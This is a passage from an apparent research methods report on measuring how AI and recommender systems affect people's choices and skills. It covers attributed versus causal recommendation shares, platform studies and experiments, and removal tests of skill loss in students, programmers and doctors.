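Moving from the council's list to the three-answer assistant cuts Amina's options by 70 per cent in the first column but not at all in the last, and she has looked at a nursery she would otherwise have missed. Moving to a single answer lowers the figure in every column. The count of kinds considered is the closest to the choice she made, and researchers can take it from a log of the pages she opened and the questions she asked. The number of options shown still matters, because she might have opened other pages on another day.

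A single answer may also reflect what Amina asked for. If she said she needed care until six, the playgroups were never options for her, and leaving them out helped her. To check, the researcher can vary the request, as in the test for effective power, treating each request like a button on the drinks machine. If four requests bring four kinds of nursery, Amina has two bits of control, even though she sees only one nursery at a time; if every request brings the same chain, she has none. As with the buttons, a request counts only if she knows she can make it.

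### What the six people can choose from

Yusuf's loss is the easiest to detect with these measures, though surveys about who decides can miss it. Counting the options shown reveals that he now sees twenty jobs instead of every local vacancy. Researchers need the site's full list of vacancies to know what he missed. Grouping the jobs by kind would also show whether the twenty are mostly warehouse work.

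Counting the options a person sees would wrongly show a large loss for Ines, who no longer looks at shelves of food because her agent shops for her. Checking whether the delivery changes when she changes her request gives the right result. If she tells the agent to buy fish, or to stop using the village shop, the delivery changes, so she has as much control over what arrives as before.

Martin used to compare several pension plans, but now he sees only one and doesn't consider it. He can approve or refuse it, which gives him at most one bit of choice. He scores zero on the repaired measure because he doesn't read the proposals and couldn't say what would happen if he refused.

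Helen's empowerment over her hours has fallen to zero, but neither a count of her options nor a survey would reveal this, because her form still offers the same shifts and she thinks it works. A researcher would have to compare the shifts people requested with the shifts they got, or have some staff request different shifts and see whether the software's schedule changed.

Rosa can book the same appointments as before, but she now has one way to book them instead of two. Her answer to the question about why she uses the system would show this. None of the option measures would show that she could lose her appointments if the operator withdrew the system, because they describe only the options she has today.

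Tomas could once do little with a bill except pay it. Now he can query it, dispute it or ask for more time, and he knows that he can. A count of the kinds of options he has, the repaired empowerment measure and a survey of opportunities would all show this gain.

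## Finding how many choices come from recommendations

A video service may hold thousands of titles, but a viewer usually looks at a few dozen that an algorithm has picked. Besides counting the options people see, researchers can count how many of their choices began with a recommendation. A *recommendation* here is any item that a system picks for someone who has not asked for it by name, whether in a row of films, a news feed or a chatbot's answer.

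### Attributed share and causal share

Let *N* be the number of choices of one kind that a person makes in a month, such as videos played or books bought. Let *R* be the number of those choices that came through a recommendation, and *C* the number that the person would not have made without a recommendation.

Attributed share = *R* / *N*

Causal share = *C* / *N*

Suppose someone plays 100 videos in a month and reaches 70 of them by clicking on recommendations. She would have found 40 of them anyway, because she was about to search for them or a friend had mentioned them. Her attributed share is 70 per cent, and her causal share is (70 − 40) / 100, or 30 per cent.

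Some studies report a different figure, *C* / *R*, the fraction of recommended choices that the recommendation caused. Here it is 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent. Companies more often report how much total use would fall without recommendations, which matters most to their revenue. Without them, this viewer might replace the 30 videos with 20 others. Her total would fall by only 10 per cent, but the 30 choices that the algorithm determined matter more for measuring her agency.

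A company can calculate *R* from its logs, but *C* depends on what the person would have done otherwise, which logs don't record.

### Where the famous figures come from

The figures that journalists and consultants quote for Netflix, YouTube and Amazon are all attributed shares, and most of them are old.

Estimates for Netflix began when it still rented DVDs by post. The blog post *The value of recommendations* (2006) quotes a New York Times report that the site had recommended roughly two-thirds of the films its subscribers rented. In 2013, McKinsey's *How retailers can keep up with consumers* put the share of Netflix viewing that came from recommendations at 75 per cent, without giving a source. The figure in use today comes from two Netflix employees, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt. They wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that the system "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed"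 and that the other 20 per cent came from search.

Saying that recommendations influence a choice is a weaker claim than saying they cause it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's (2015) figure of 80 per cent also appears to include people who open Netflix to watch the next episode of a series, because they count the row of half-watched programmes among the recommender's algorithms and credit everything except search to the recommender. Later studies of recommendations by Netflix researchers leave that row out. Even so, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) applies the 80 per cent to the 97 billion hours that people watched in the first half of 2026, citing the 2015 article.

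YouTube's figure comes from a January 2018 panel discussion, where Neal Mohan, the company's chief product officer, described how much viewing its recommendations drive. The technology site CNET reported "more than 75 percent", then corrected this to more than 70 per cent five hours later. VideoNuze's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) reproduces the correction, while CBS News' *CES* (2018) still gives the higher number. Quartz and others repeated the corrected figure. That figure predates changes YouTube made to its algorithm in 2019, so it is a poor guide to viewing today.

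The origin of Amazon's 35 per cent figure is the least clear. McKinsey says, again without a source, that 35 per cent of Amazon purchases come from recommendations, and the blog Purple Motes traces the number only to an "unsourced report". The blog also quotes Greg Linden, a former Amazon employee, who said that personalisation accounted for well over 20 per cent of sales when he left in 2002.

People who repeat the 35 per cent figure sometimes turn it into a causal claim. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a review of the field, mentions reports that recommendations brought Amazon 35 per cent of *additional* revenue, but says companies more often report direct increases of between 1 and 5 per cent. Both figures could be right if the first is the share of sales attributed to recommendations and the second is the rise in total sales.

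### What came out in court

More recent figures come from an antitrust case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, unsuccessfully accused Meta of monopolising apps for keeping up with friends. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) reports, from Meta's internal data, that in January 2025 Americans spent 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends.

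Subtracting these figures from 100 leaves a remainder that includes posts from accounts people chose to follow, so it can't all be counted as recommended. The figures for Reels, Meta's short videos, are more useful because an algorithm selects Reels from accounts the viewer has neither befriended nor followed. Americans spent most of their time on Instagram watching Reels, so the attributed share there was above 50 per cent. On TikTok, people spent more than 70 per cent of their time on the For You page, a feed of videos that an algorithm predicts they will want to see next.

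In the FTC's monopoly case against Meta, the court found that friends' original posts made up under 15 per cent of the posts in Facebook's main feed and 5 per cent of those in Instagram's. These are shares of posts, not of time spent. Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC's monopoly case fails* (2026) reports that Meta repeated both numbers in an appeal brief in August 2026. Meta had a reason to stress how little its users see of their friends, since its defence was that it competes with TikTok and YouTube. But the FTC had the chance to challenge the figures at trial, so they are more trustworthy than a remark on a conference panel.

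The share of choices attributed to recommendations can also rise for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. An internal Instagram presentation concluded that the app's ranking probably wasn't the reason people saw fewer posts from friends. Friends were posting less in public and sending each other more private messages, so Instagram had fewer of their posts to show.

### Estimating the causal share on Amazon

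Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, found a way to estimate what recommendations cause without Amazon's help. Their example is a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Someone who needs gloves probably needs a hat too, and might have searched for one. They call such a click a *convenience click*, because the recommendation only saved the shopper some effort, and divide all clicks from one product to another into two parts:

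*r* = *ρ*(*v* − *v*′) + *σv*′

Here *r* is the number of clicks on the recommendation and *v* is the number of views of the first product's page. Of those views, *v*′ are by people who might have reached the second product without the recommendation, and *σ* is the rate at which they would have done so, so the second term is the number of convenience clicks. The first term is the number of causal clicks, and *ρ* is the rate at which the remaining views lead to them.

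Nobody can observe *v*′, so Sharma, Hofman and Watts looked for days when views of one product suddenly jumped, perhaps because its author had been on television, while direct visits to the product recommended beside it stayed level. Level direct visits suggest that no more people than usual wanted the second product. If so, *v*′ has not changed, and the recommendation must have caused any extra clicks.

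Suppose a book's page usually gets 100 views a day, which lead to 12 clicks on a recommended book. After a television interview, the page gets 600 views and 27 clicks. The 500 extra views brought 15 extra clicks, so *ρ* is 3 per cent. On an ordinary day, recommendations would then cause at most 3 clicks (3 per cent of 100 views), although a simple count would include all 12.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts applied this to the browsing records of 2.1 million people over nine months to May 2014 and found 4,774 such jumps. About 30 per cent of all views of Amazon product pages came through recommendations. They estimated *ρ* at about 3 per cent and found that at most a quarter of the clicks on recommendations were causal.

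Multiplying the two gives a causal share of 7 or 8 per cent of page views, compared with an attributed share of 30 per cent. This figure is rough because the 30 per cent covers every kind of recommendation on Amazon, while the quarter covers only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought". But the same paper describes an experiment that points to an effect of similar size. A Latin American shopping site randomly showed or withheld recommendations for 600,000 users, and those who saw them viewed 5 to 9 per cent more pages.

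The estimate could be too low, because people who come to Amazon for a book they saw on television may be less inclined to browse than its usual visitors. The records also covered only people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar in Internet Explorer, and didn't include purchases.

### Experiments that withhold or replace recommendations

A company can estimate causal effects more directly by changing what some users see. In the 2026 Netflix study, Aridor and colleagues compared two groups among 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the starting algorithm, and the other got every improvement Netflix released during that time. The improvements led people to watch more, rely more on recommendations, and shift some viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. A rising attributed share may therefore mean, as the researchers argue, that an algorithm has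 become better at finding things people like.

Nobody in that experiment went without recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates what would happen if Netflix replaced its system, using a statistical model built from the viewing of about two million Americans. The model predicts that *engagement*, the chance that a person watches something on a given day, would fall by 4 per cent with the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier, 12 per cent if everyone saw the most popular titles, and 16 per cent if the recommendations were random. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that showed some kinds of title more often and others less. Its predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

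These percentages describe the fall in the total, so they do not give the causal share. Someone given random recommendations might still watch television every evening but see quite different programmes.

Another result in the same study comes closer to measuring how many choices come from recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues compared people to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who do not get the recommendation, and asked why the first group is so much more likely to watch it. They attributed 51.3 per cent of the gap to the first group already being more inclined to watch the title, 6.8 per cent to the effect that a recommendation would have on anybody, and 41.9 per cent to Netflix directing recommendations at people who are swayed by them more than average.

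The study also found that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance of watching it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a certain film unprompted on a given day, and 3 in 1,000 would if Netflix recommended it. The percentages then imply that among the people Netflix picks, about 16 in 1,000 would watch the film without a recommendation and 30 would watch it with one, so roughly half of the recommended plays would have happened anyway. This estimate applies averages over thousands of titles to a single film, but it suggests that recommendations cause a larger fraction of choices on Netflix than on Amazon. That would make sense, because fewer people open Netflix with a particular item in mind.

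According to testimony that the court accepted, Meta introduced Reels to most Instagram users but not to a control group, and those with Reels spent 48 per cent more time on the app. If the control group spent 100 minutes, the others spent 148, so they would otherwise have spent about a third of their Instagram time elsewhere. The experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of short videos, which some people would enjoy in any order. Changing the algorithm alone can have a much smaller effect. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) reports that the largest update yet to the ranking of Reels increased visits to Instagram by 0.15 per cent.

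### Bots that copy real viewers

Researchers outside YouTube cannot switch off its recommendations for large numbers of people, but they can build bots that act as viewers. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* to test whether the recommender pushes people towards highly partisan videos. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans who had let researchers record their browsing, and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels.

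For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so that the recommender had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The second always watched the top recommendation beside the current video, the third a random one from that list, and the fourth a random one from the home page. Hosseinmardi and colleagues subtracted the partisanship of each rule-following bot's videos from that of the real person's videos, and attributed the difference to the person's own preferences.

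On average, the bots that only followed recommendations saw less partisan content than the real people did. The gap was small for viewers of centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. These bots had an attributed share of 100 per cent by design, so a share that high can accompany more moderate viewing than a person would choose.

However, the real people had been using YouTube with its recommendations switched on. Some of the videos in their histories probably came from recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the researchers treat as the users' own. The study shows what happens when a person stops choosing videos and starts following recommendations, but not what that person would have liked if YouTube had never recommended anything. It also tested only partisanship, and a recommender could suggest politically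 moderate videos while steering people to watch for longer than they meant to.

### Purchases through AI assistants

Counting the choices that come from recommendations is harder when the advice and the choice happen in different places. Netflix recommends a film and plays it, so its log covers both. But if a person asks a chatbot which kettle to buy, closes the chat, and goes to a shop's website an hour later, the shop will record a direct visit.

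Suppose a shop sells 1,000 kettles in a month. Fifty buyers arrive by clicking a link in a chatbot's answer, and 30 of them would have bought the same kettle anyway. Another 60 ask a chatbot and then come to the shop without clicking a link, and 40 of those buy a model they would not otherwise have considered. The attributed share includes only the 50 who clicked, so it is 5 per cent. The causal share includes the 20 + 40 buyers whose choice the chatbot changed, so it is 6 per cent. On Amazon, the attributed share greatly overstated the causal share, but for AI assistants it could be an understatement.

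Researchers can find the missing buyers by asking recent customers whether they consulted an AI system, what they had planned to buy beforehand, and whether the answer changed their plan. They should also distinguish four figures: the share of shoppers who have ever asked an assistant about a product, the share of visits that come from an assistant's links, the share of purchases that follow its advice, and the share of purchases that an agent completes itself. The first will usually be much larger than the last. Growth rates can also mislead, since a tenfold rise from one purchase in 10,000 brings the share to only one in 1,000.

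For purchases that an agent makes alone, the share attributed to recommendations is 100 per cent by definition, so measuring it is uninformative. It is more useful to change the agent's instructions and see whether the purchase changes, as in the test for effective power.

### Getting the data

**Platform logs** are the most complete source. A good log records the recommendations a person saw but ignored as well as the ones they clicked, and the company can randomise what people see. But outsiders depend on the company to share the results. The 2026 Netflix experiment had six authors, all of whom worked for Netflix during the project, and Meta's tests became public because a regulator sued.

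**Browser extensions** let researchers record people's activity without the company's agreement. The Amazon study used data from a toolbar that saved the address of every page people visited. Amazon's addresses contain a code for the kind of link that led to the page, so the researchers could tell whether someone had clicked a search result or a recommendation. Extensions miss what people do in phone apps. Many also record only the pages people open, so researchers who want to know what else was offered need an extension that saves the recommendations shown on the screen.

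**Data donation** also covers phone use. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They can give this copy to researchers, who can then ask them about particular choices, which is especially useful for measuring agency. But the files may list what someone watched without showing how they found it, and people willing to share their history may not be typical.

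Article 40 of the **EU's Digital Services Act** lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern *systemic risks* in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights, public health or elections. Researchers studying whether recommendations weaken people's agency would therefore have to explain how weaker agency relates to such a risk.

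Article 38 of the same law may be just as useful, because it requires these platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. A researcher could ask volunteers to use each version for a month, in random order, and compare what each person watched or bought. This would estimate the effect of personalisation but not of recommendations as a whole, since the version without profiling may still promote popular items. Because people's choices vary from month to month, the results would be more reliable for a group than for any one volunteer.

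### Help or steering

A high share of choices from recommendations, even a high causal share, has two very different explanations. One is that recommendations may help people find what they already want. Netflix had about 7,000 titles in the United States in late 2025, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of looking. Somebody who discovers a favourite film through a recommendation has made a choice they would not have made alone, and is better off for it.

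Recommendations may also shape what people want without their noticing, or keep them doing something they would rather stop. The statistical model of Netflix cannot show whether this happens, because it represents a recommendation as a single boost to a title's appeal, whether the recommendation informed the viewer or only made the title easier to reach. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore decline to say how much users gain.

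The court took a firmer view, concluding that Meta was giving its customers what they want. Facebook's users say in surveys that they want more posts from friends. But when Facebook showed some users 20 per cent more of these posts and others 20 per cent fewer, both groups spent about as much time on the app as before. The judge concluded that people's behaviour did not match their survey answers.

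The experiment is weak evidence for that. If friends' posts made up 15 per cent of the feed at the time, the experiment changed their share to 18 or 12 per cent, which many people would not notice. Time spent also may not reflect what people value. Someone could spend twenty minutes on either news from friends or strangers' videos, but enjoy the news more.

One extra measure that can help to separate the two explanations is regret. The next day, a researcher picks a few of the person's choices and asks whether they would make them again. People also regret films they found themselves, so the researcher should compare regret over recommended choices with regret over self-found ones. The questions should be about particular items, because opinions of a company mostly follow the news. Scores in Meta's own surveys of whether people thought it cared about its users improved when Mark Zuckerberg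 announced that he would give away much of his wealth.

Another measure is agreement with stated preferences. Before the month begins, people say what they would like to watch, read or buy more or less of, and the researcher checks how many recommended choices fit. A third measure is how often people use search or subscriptions, which shows whether they still start some choices themselves. A fall in that use is ambiguous, since good recommendations make searching unnecessary, so the researcher needs to interpret it alongside the other two measures.

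Take two imaginary viewers, Priya and Owen, who have the same shares as the viewer at the start of this section.

| In one month | Priya | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed share | 70% | 70% |
| Causal share | 30% | 30% |
| Recommended videos regretted the next day | 4 of 70 | 28 of 70 |
| Self-found videos regretted the next day | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Recommended videos that fit what they said they wanted | 60 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
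| Videos from search or subscriptions, a year earlier | 32 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

The recommendations Priya gets seem to serve her well. Owen used to find most of his videos himself, but now he spends much of his time watching things he didn't ask for and isn't glad to have seen.

People's wants adapt to what they are shown, so it is best to record their stated preferences before they start using a service. Researchers can also test whether a recommender adjusts when a person's preferences change. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots with a history of watching far-right videos switch to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the list beside the video within 30 videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before switching. They stayed on the home page longer, especially for bots that had watched 120. A viewer can therefore change their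 recommendations, but only after watching many videos that differ from their old pattern.

### What the shares would show for the six people

Yusuf's attributed share rises from zero to 100 per cent, because an algorithm now picks every job he sees. His causal share rises too, because he would have applied for the apprenticeship if he had seen it. If the warehouse job had been his favourite, only his attributed share would have risen.

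Martin's pension choices also come entirely from recommendations. If he would have picked the same plan from the brochures, his causal share is zero and he wouldn't regret the choice, but he has still lost his effective power.

If the agent's picks count as recommendations, Ines's attributed share is near 100 per cent. This is a false alarm, because her causal share is low (she would have bought much the same food herself) and what arrives fits what she asked for.

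Neither share measures anything about Helen or Rosa, because no system recommends shifts to Helen, and Rosa asks for the appointments she wants and gets them.

Tomas may have the highest causal share of the six, because he would not have disputed his heating bill without the AI system. But he had long thought some of his bills were wrong, so the system helped him act on his own wishes. A researcher who took a high causal share as a sign of lost agency would wrongly put him among the worst affected. Asking him what he wanted before he had the system would prevent this mistake.

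## Testing what people can do without AI

*Fallback capability* is what someone can still do, alone or with other people's help, when an AI system is unavailable or they refuse to use it. A person who follows nearly all of a system's recommendations is still in a strong position if she could stop tomorrow and get what she wants some other way. She can turn down bad advice, leave a supplier that raises its prices, and carry on when the system breaks down. This matters for Pettit's worry about dependence, because a supplier has less power over someone who could easily leave. Researchers can ask people in surveys whether they could manage without a system, but many have not tried for years, so researchers need to test them.

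### What a fallback consists of

Suppose Bea, a self-employed decorator, has let an AI system prepare her tax return for the past three years. Her *retained skill* is how well she can still fill in a return herself. Her *alternatives* are the people and ordinary tools that could help her, such as an accountant, a sister who keeps books, or the tax office's helpline. *Switching* takes time and money. The accountant charges £300 and has no appointment for three weeks, and Bea would need a weekend to get her receipts out of the AI system. She also needs *permission* to switch. The tax office might accept only returns filed through approved software, just as an employer might require staff to use an AI system.

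Averaging the four would be a mistake, because a good accountant can make up for lost skill but nothing can make up for a lack of permission. Bea has a fallback if the tax office lets her do without the system and either she or someone she can reach could finish the return in time. Two months before the deadline, her accountant could do it. Ten days before, he couldn't, so unless her sister or the helpline can step in, she has a fallback only if she can finish the return herself.

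Researchers can check everything except skill without taking the AI system away. They can ring the helpline and time the wait, ask accountants for quotes, and read the tax office's rules. But an alternative that works for one person may fail when everyone needs it. A helpline that answers in ten minutes on a normal day will not if a popular AI system fails in the week before the deadline. Researchers should separately record whether Bea could switch to a rival AI system, because switching would end her reliance on her supplier but not on AI.

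### The gap and the fall

Suppose Bea scores 90 out of 100 on a set of practice tax returns with the AI system and 60 without it. To measure how much skill she has lost, we need to compare the 60 with her score from before she ever used the system. If that score was 70, she has lost 10 points, not 30.

Gap = assisted score now − unassisted score now = 90 − 60 = 30

Fall = unassisted score before adoption − unassisted score now = 70 − 60 = 10

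The gap can grow because the AI improves. If next year's version raises Bea's assisted score to 95 while she still scores 60 alone, the gap rises to 35, although she has lost no more skill. The gap can also stay level while her skill declines. If the supplier's cost-cutting lowers her assisted score to 85 while her score alone drops to 55, the gap is still 30.

The gap measures how much Bea would lose by refusing the system today. With her old skill, she would have lost 20 points by refusing. Now she would lose 30, so her supplier can probably charge her more, even if its product is no better.

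Comparing scores from different kinds of tests can also be misleading. In a pilot analysis, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the analysis could not show that AI caused the difference.

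### Designing a removal test

A *removal test* measures how well people perform without an AI system they normally use. To measure any decline, researchers must have tested the same people before they adopted the system, using tasks of equal difficulty but different content. They also need a control group of similar people who don't use the system. Ideally, researchers would decide at random who gets it first.

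Suppose Bea is typical of the people who adopted the system. The control group shows how much of their 10-point fall the system caused:

| What happens to the control group | Its score before | Its score now | Effect of AI on the users' unassisted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rules become harder | 70 | 67 | −7 |
| Nothing changes | 70 | 70 | −10 |
| People learn from doing their own returns | 70 | 74 | −14 |

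In the last case, the users lost 10 points of skill and missed another 4 they would have gained from practice. For children and trainees, the missed gains may be larger than the loss.

The test without AI should have two rounds. In the first, people work alone, which tests the skill they have kept. In the second, they may use anything except AI, including books, websites and other people, which comes closer to testing everything they could fall back on. Researchers should pay some participants for correct answers, because a person who has lost the AI system may do badly out of annoyance rather than inability. They should also warn some participants in advance, since people can prepare for a planned withdrawal but not for a breakdown.

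A single test can't show whether a skill is rusty or lost. If Bea scores 60 on the first day, 66 after a week of practice and 70 after three weeks, her recovery time is three weeks. That delay hardly matters for a yearly tax return if she starts early, but a pilot whose automatic controls fail has no time to practice, so the first-day score is the relevant one. Every test is also practice, so the control group should take the same tests on the same days.

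### Experiments with people who are learning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

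| Experiment | Recruited | Analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped without AI (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 354 | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 667 | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but someone in the AI group with poor arithmetic could reach three by copying the assistant's answers. They dropped 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the latter. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI, and dropped 41 from each group. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

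The difference in skipping in the second experiment was not statistically significant (P = 0.239), so the evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is weaker than the evidence that it makes them solve fewer problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect was concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. These people later solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped 13 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may already have differed in how hard they were willing to work. Their scores on the first test were similar, but that test had only three easy fraction problems and can't rule this out.

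These experiments mainly measure the effect of missed practice. The control group had just spent about ten minutes solving similar problems unaided, and in both fraction experiments one of the three final problems had already appeared among the practice problems. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

A longer experiment found a similar effect at a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, published in 2025 by Bastani and co-authors, compared nearly a thousand pupils. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions across about fifty classes. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

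In practice sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the textbook group, and those with the hint-giving version did 127 per cent better. When the researchers took AI away, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it. Pupils with the hint-giving version largely avoided this harm, even though they had the largest gap between assisted and unassisted work. Ranking the two chatbots by that gap would therefore have wrongly favoured the ordinary one.

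Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a small randomised trial with professionals. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, those who had used AI scored lower on a quiz, and how much lower depended on how they had used it. This fits the pattern among Liu and colleagues' participants and the Turkish pupils, for whom asking for answers did more harm than asking for help.

Researchers can sometimes find a removal test in existing records. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste its word problems into a chatbot, but its graph problems require them to move points and lines on the screen, so the graph problems serve as a control. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems while studying fell by 27 per cent relative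 to graph problems.

In supervised tests, where students could not use AI, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. That would lower a 70 per cent chance of a correct answer to about 64 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, so a researcher who used only those tests would have concluded that students were learning more.

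The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues also could not tell which students used AI, and they compared different students in different years. Their data suggest that recent students learned less, but do not show that anyone forgot what they once knew.

### Two studies of experienced doctors

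Researchers have studied colonoscopy to find out whether people lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

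With AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3 per cent, 2.9 percentage points higher than without it. A hospital that compared only its AI days with its other days would have credited the system with that improvement and missed the 6.0-point fall in the detection rate without AI.

It is less clear that AI caused the fall, because the study had no control group of centres without AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The records did not include how long each examination took.

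The detection rate with AI is another reason for doubt, because it was lower than the doctors' earlier rate without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. A change in patients or working conditions would explain why both later rates were low. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for American specialists, judged that other differences between the patients had probably affected the result. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

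*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the design such a test needs. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure related to adenoma detection.

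| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant gain or loss of skill in either group once the AI was removed.

This does not refute the Polish study, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI was gone. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover once they know it is gone for good. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian co-authors suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, how long doctors take to recover matters more than their first score without AI.

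The Norwegian trial was also too small to exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors had also gained nothing from AI, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to lose skill. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after AI was removed. Trainees usually improve over two years, and the trial had no control group that never used AI, so nobody can tell whether these trainees would have improved more without it.

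### Going without AI for a few days

The studies of skill leave out the other parts of a fallback. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines all of them. The researchers asked ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea to stop using them for four working days. The participants, mostly students in their twenties, wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

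Participants knew people they could ask but felt that asking would burden them, and one feared looking lazy for asking something easy to look up. Two of those who did ask found people more helpful than AI. Searching the web took longer than participants remembered, and they put off some tasks until the study was over. Nobody formally required them to use AI, but one said a professor had told him to use it to get paperwork over with, and others thought people who didn't use it would fall behind.

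That pressure can make a fallback less useful even when the person has lost no skill. If Bea's customers come to expect a detailed quotation within an hour because other decorators use AI, she will get less work than she used to from a quotation that takes her an evening to write by hand.

The study was too small to show how common these experiences are. It also had no control group, and participants could choose an easy week to take part. One said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due. A diary of four days without coding would not reveal that such a person has no fallback for coding.

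An unplanned outage avoids this problem because nobody chooses when it happens. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that many websites rely on, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Researchers could compare what regular users and non-users finished on the day of such an outage, and measure how quickly the users caught up. They would have to account for the other websites that failed at the same time. A few hours without AI would also mostly show which tasks people can postpone.

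Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 lasted longer, and three studies used it to see how programmers managed, measuring their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that programmers affiliated with an organisation were about 50 per cent less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, but that their releases quickly recovered and their overall activity showed no systematic change.

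*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that experienced programmers produced about as much during Italy's ban on ChatGPT as before, apart from slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and their work was better. But *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the productivity of Italian open-source developers fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban, compared with similar developers elsewhere, and returned to its old level afterwards.

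The studies measured different kinds of output over different periods, so they don't settle whether the ban helped or hurt. None found a lasting collapse, but some people may have got round the ban with software that hides a user's location. ChatGPT had also been available for only about four months, so few people had had time to lose a skill or a human alternative, and the ban was a much easier test than a similar one would be now.

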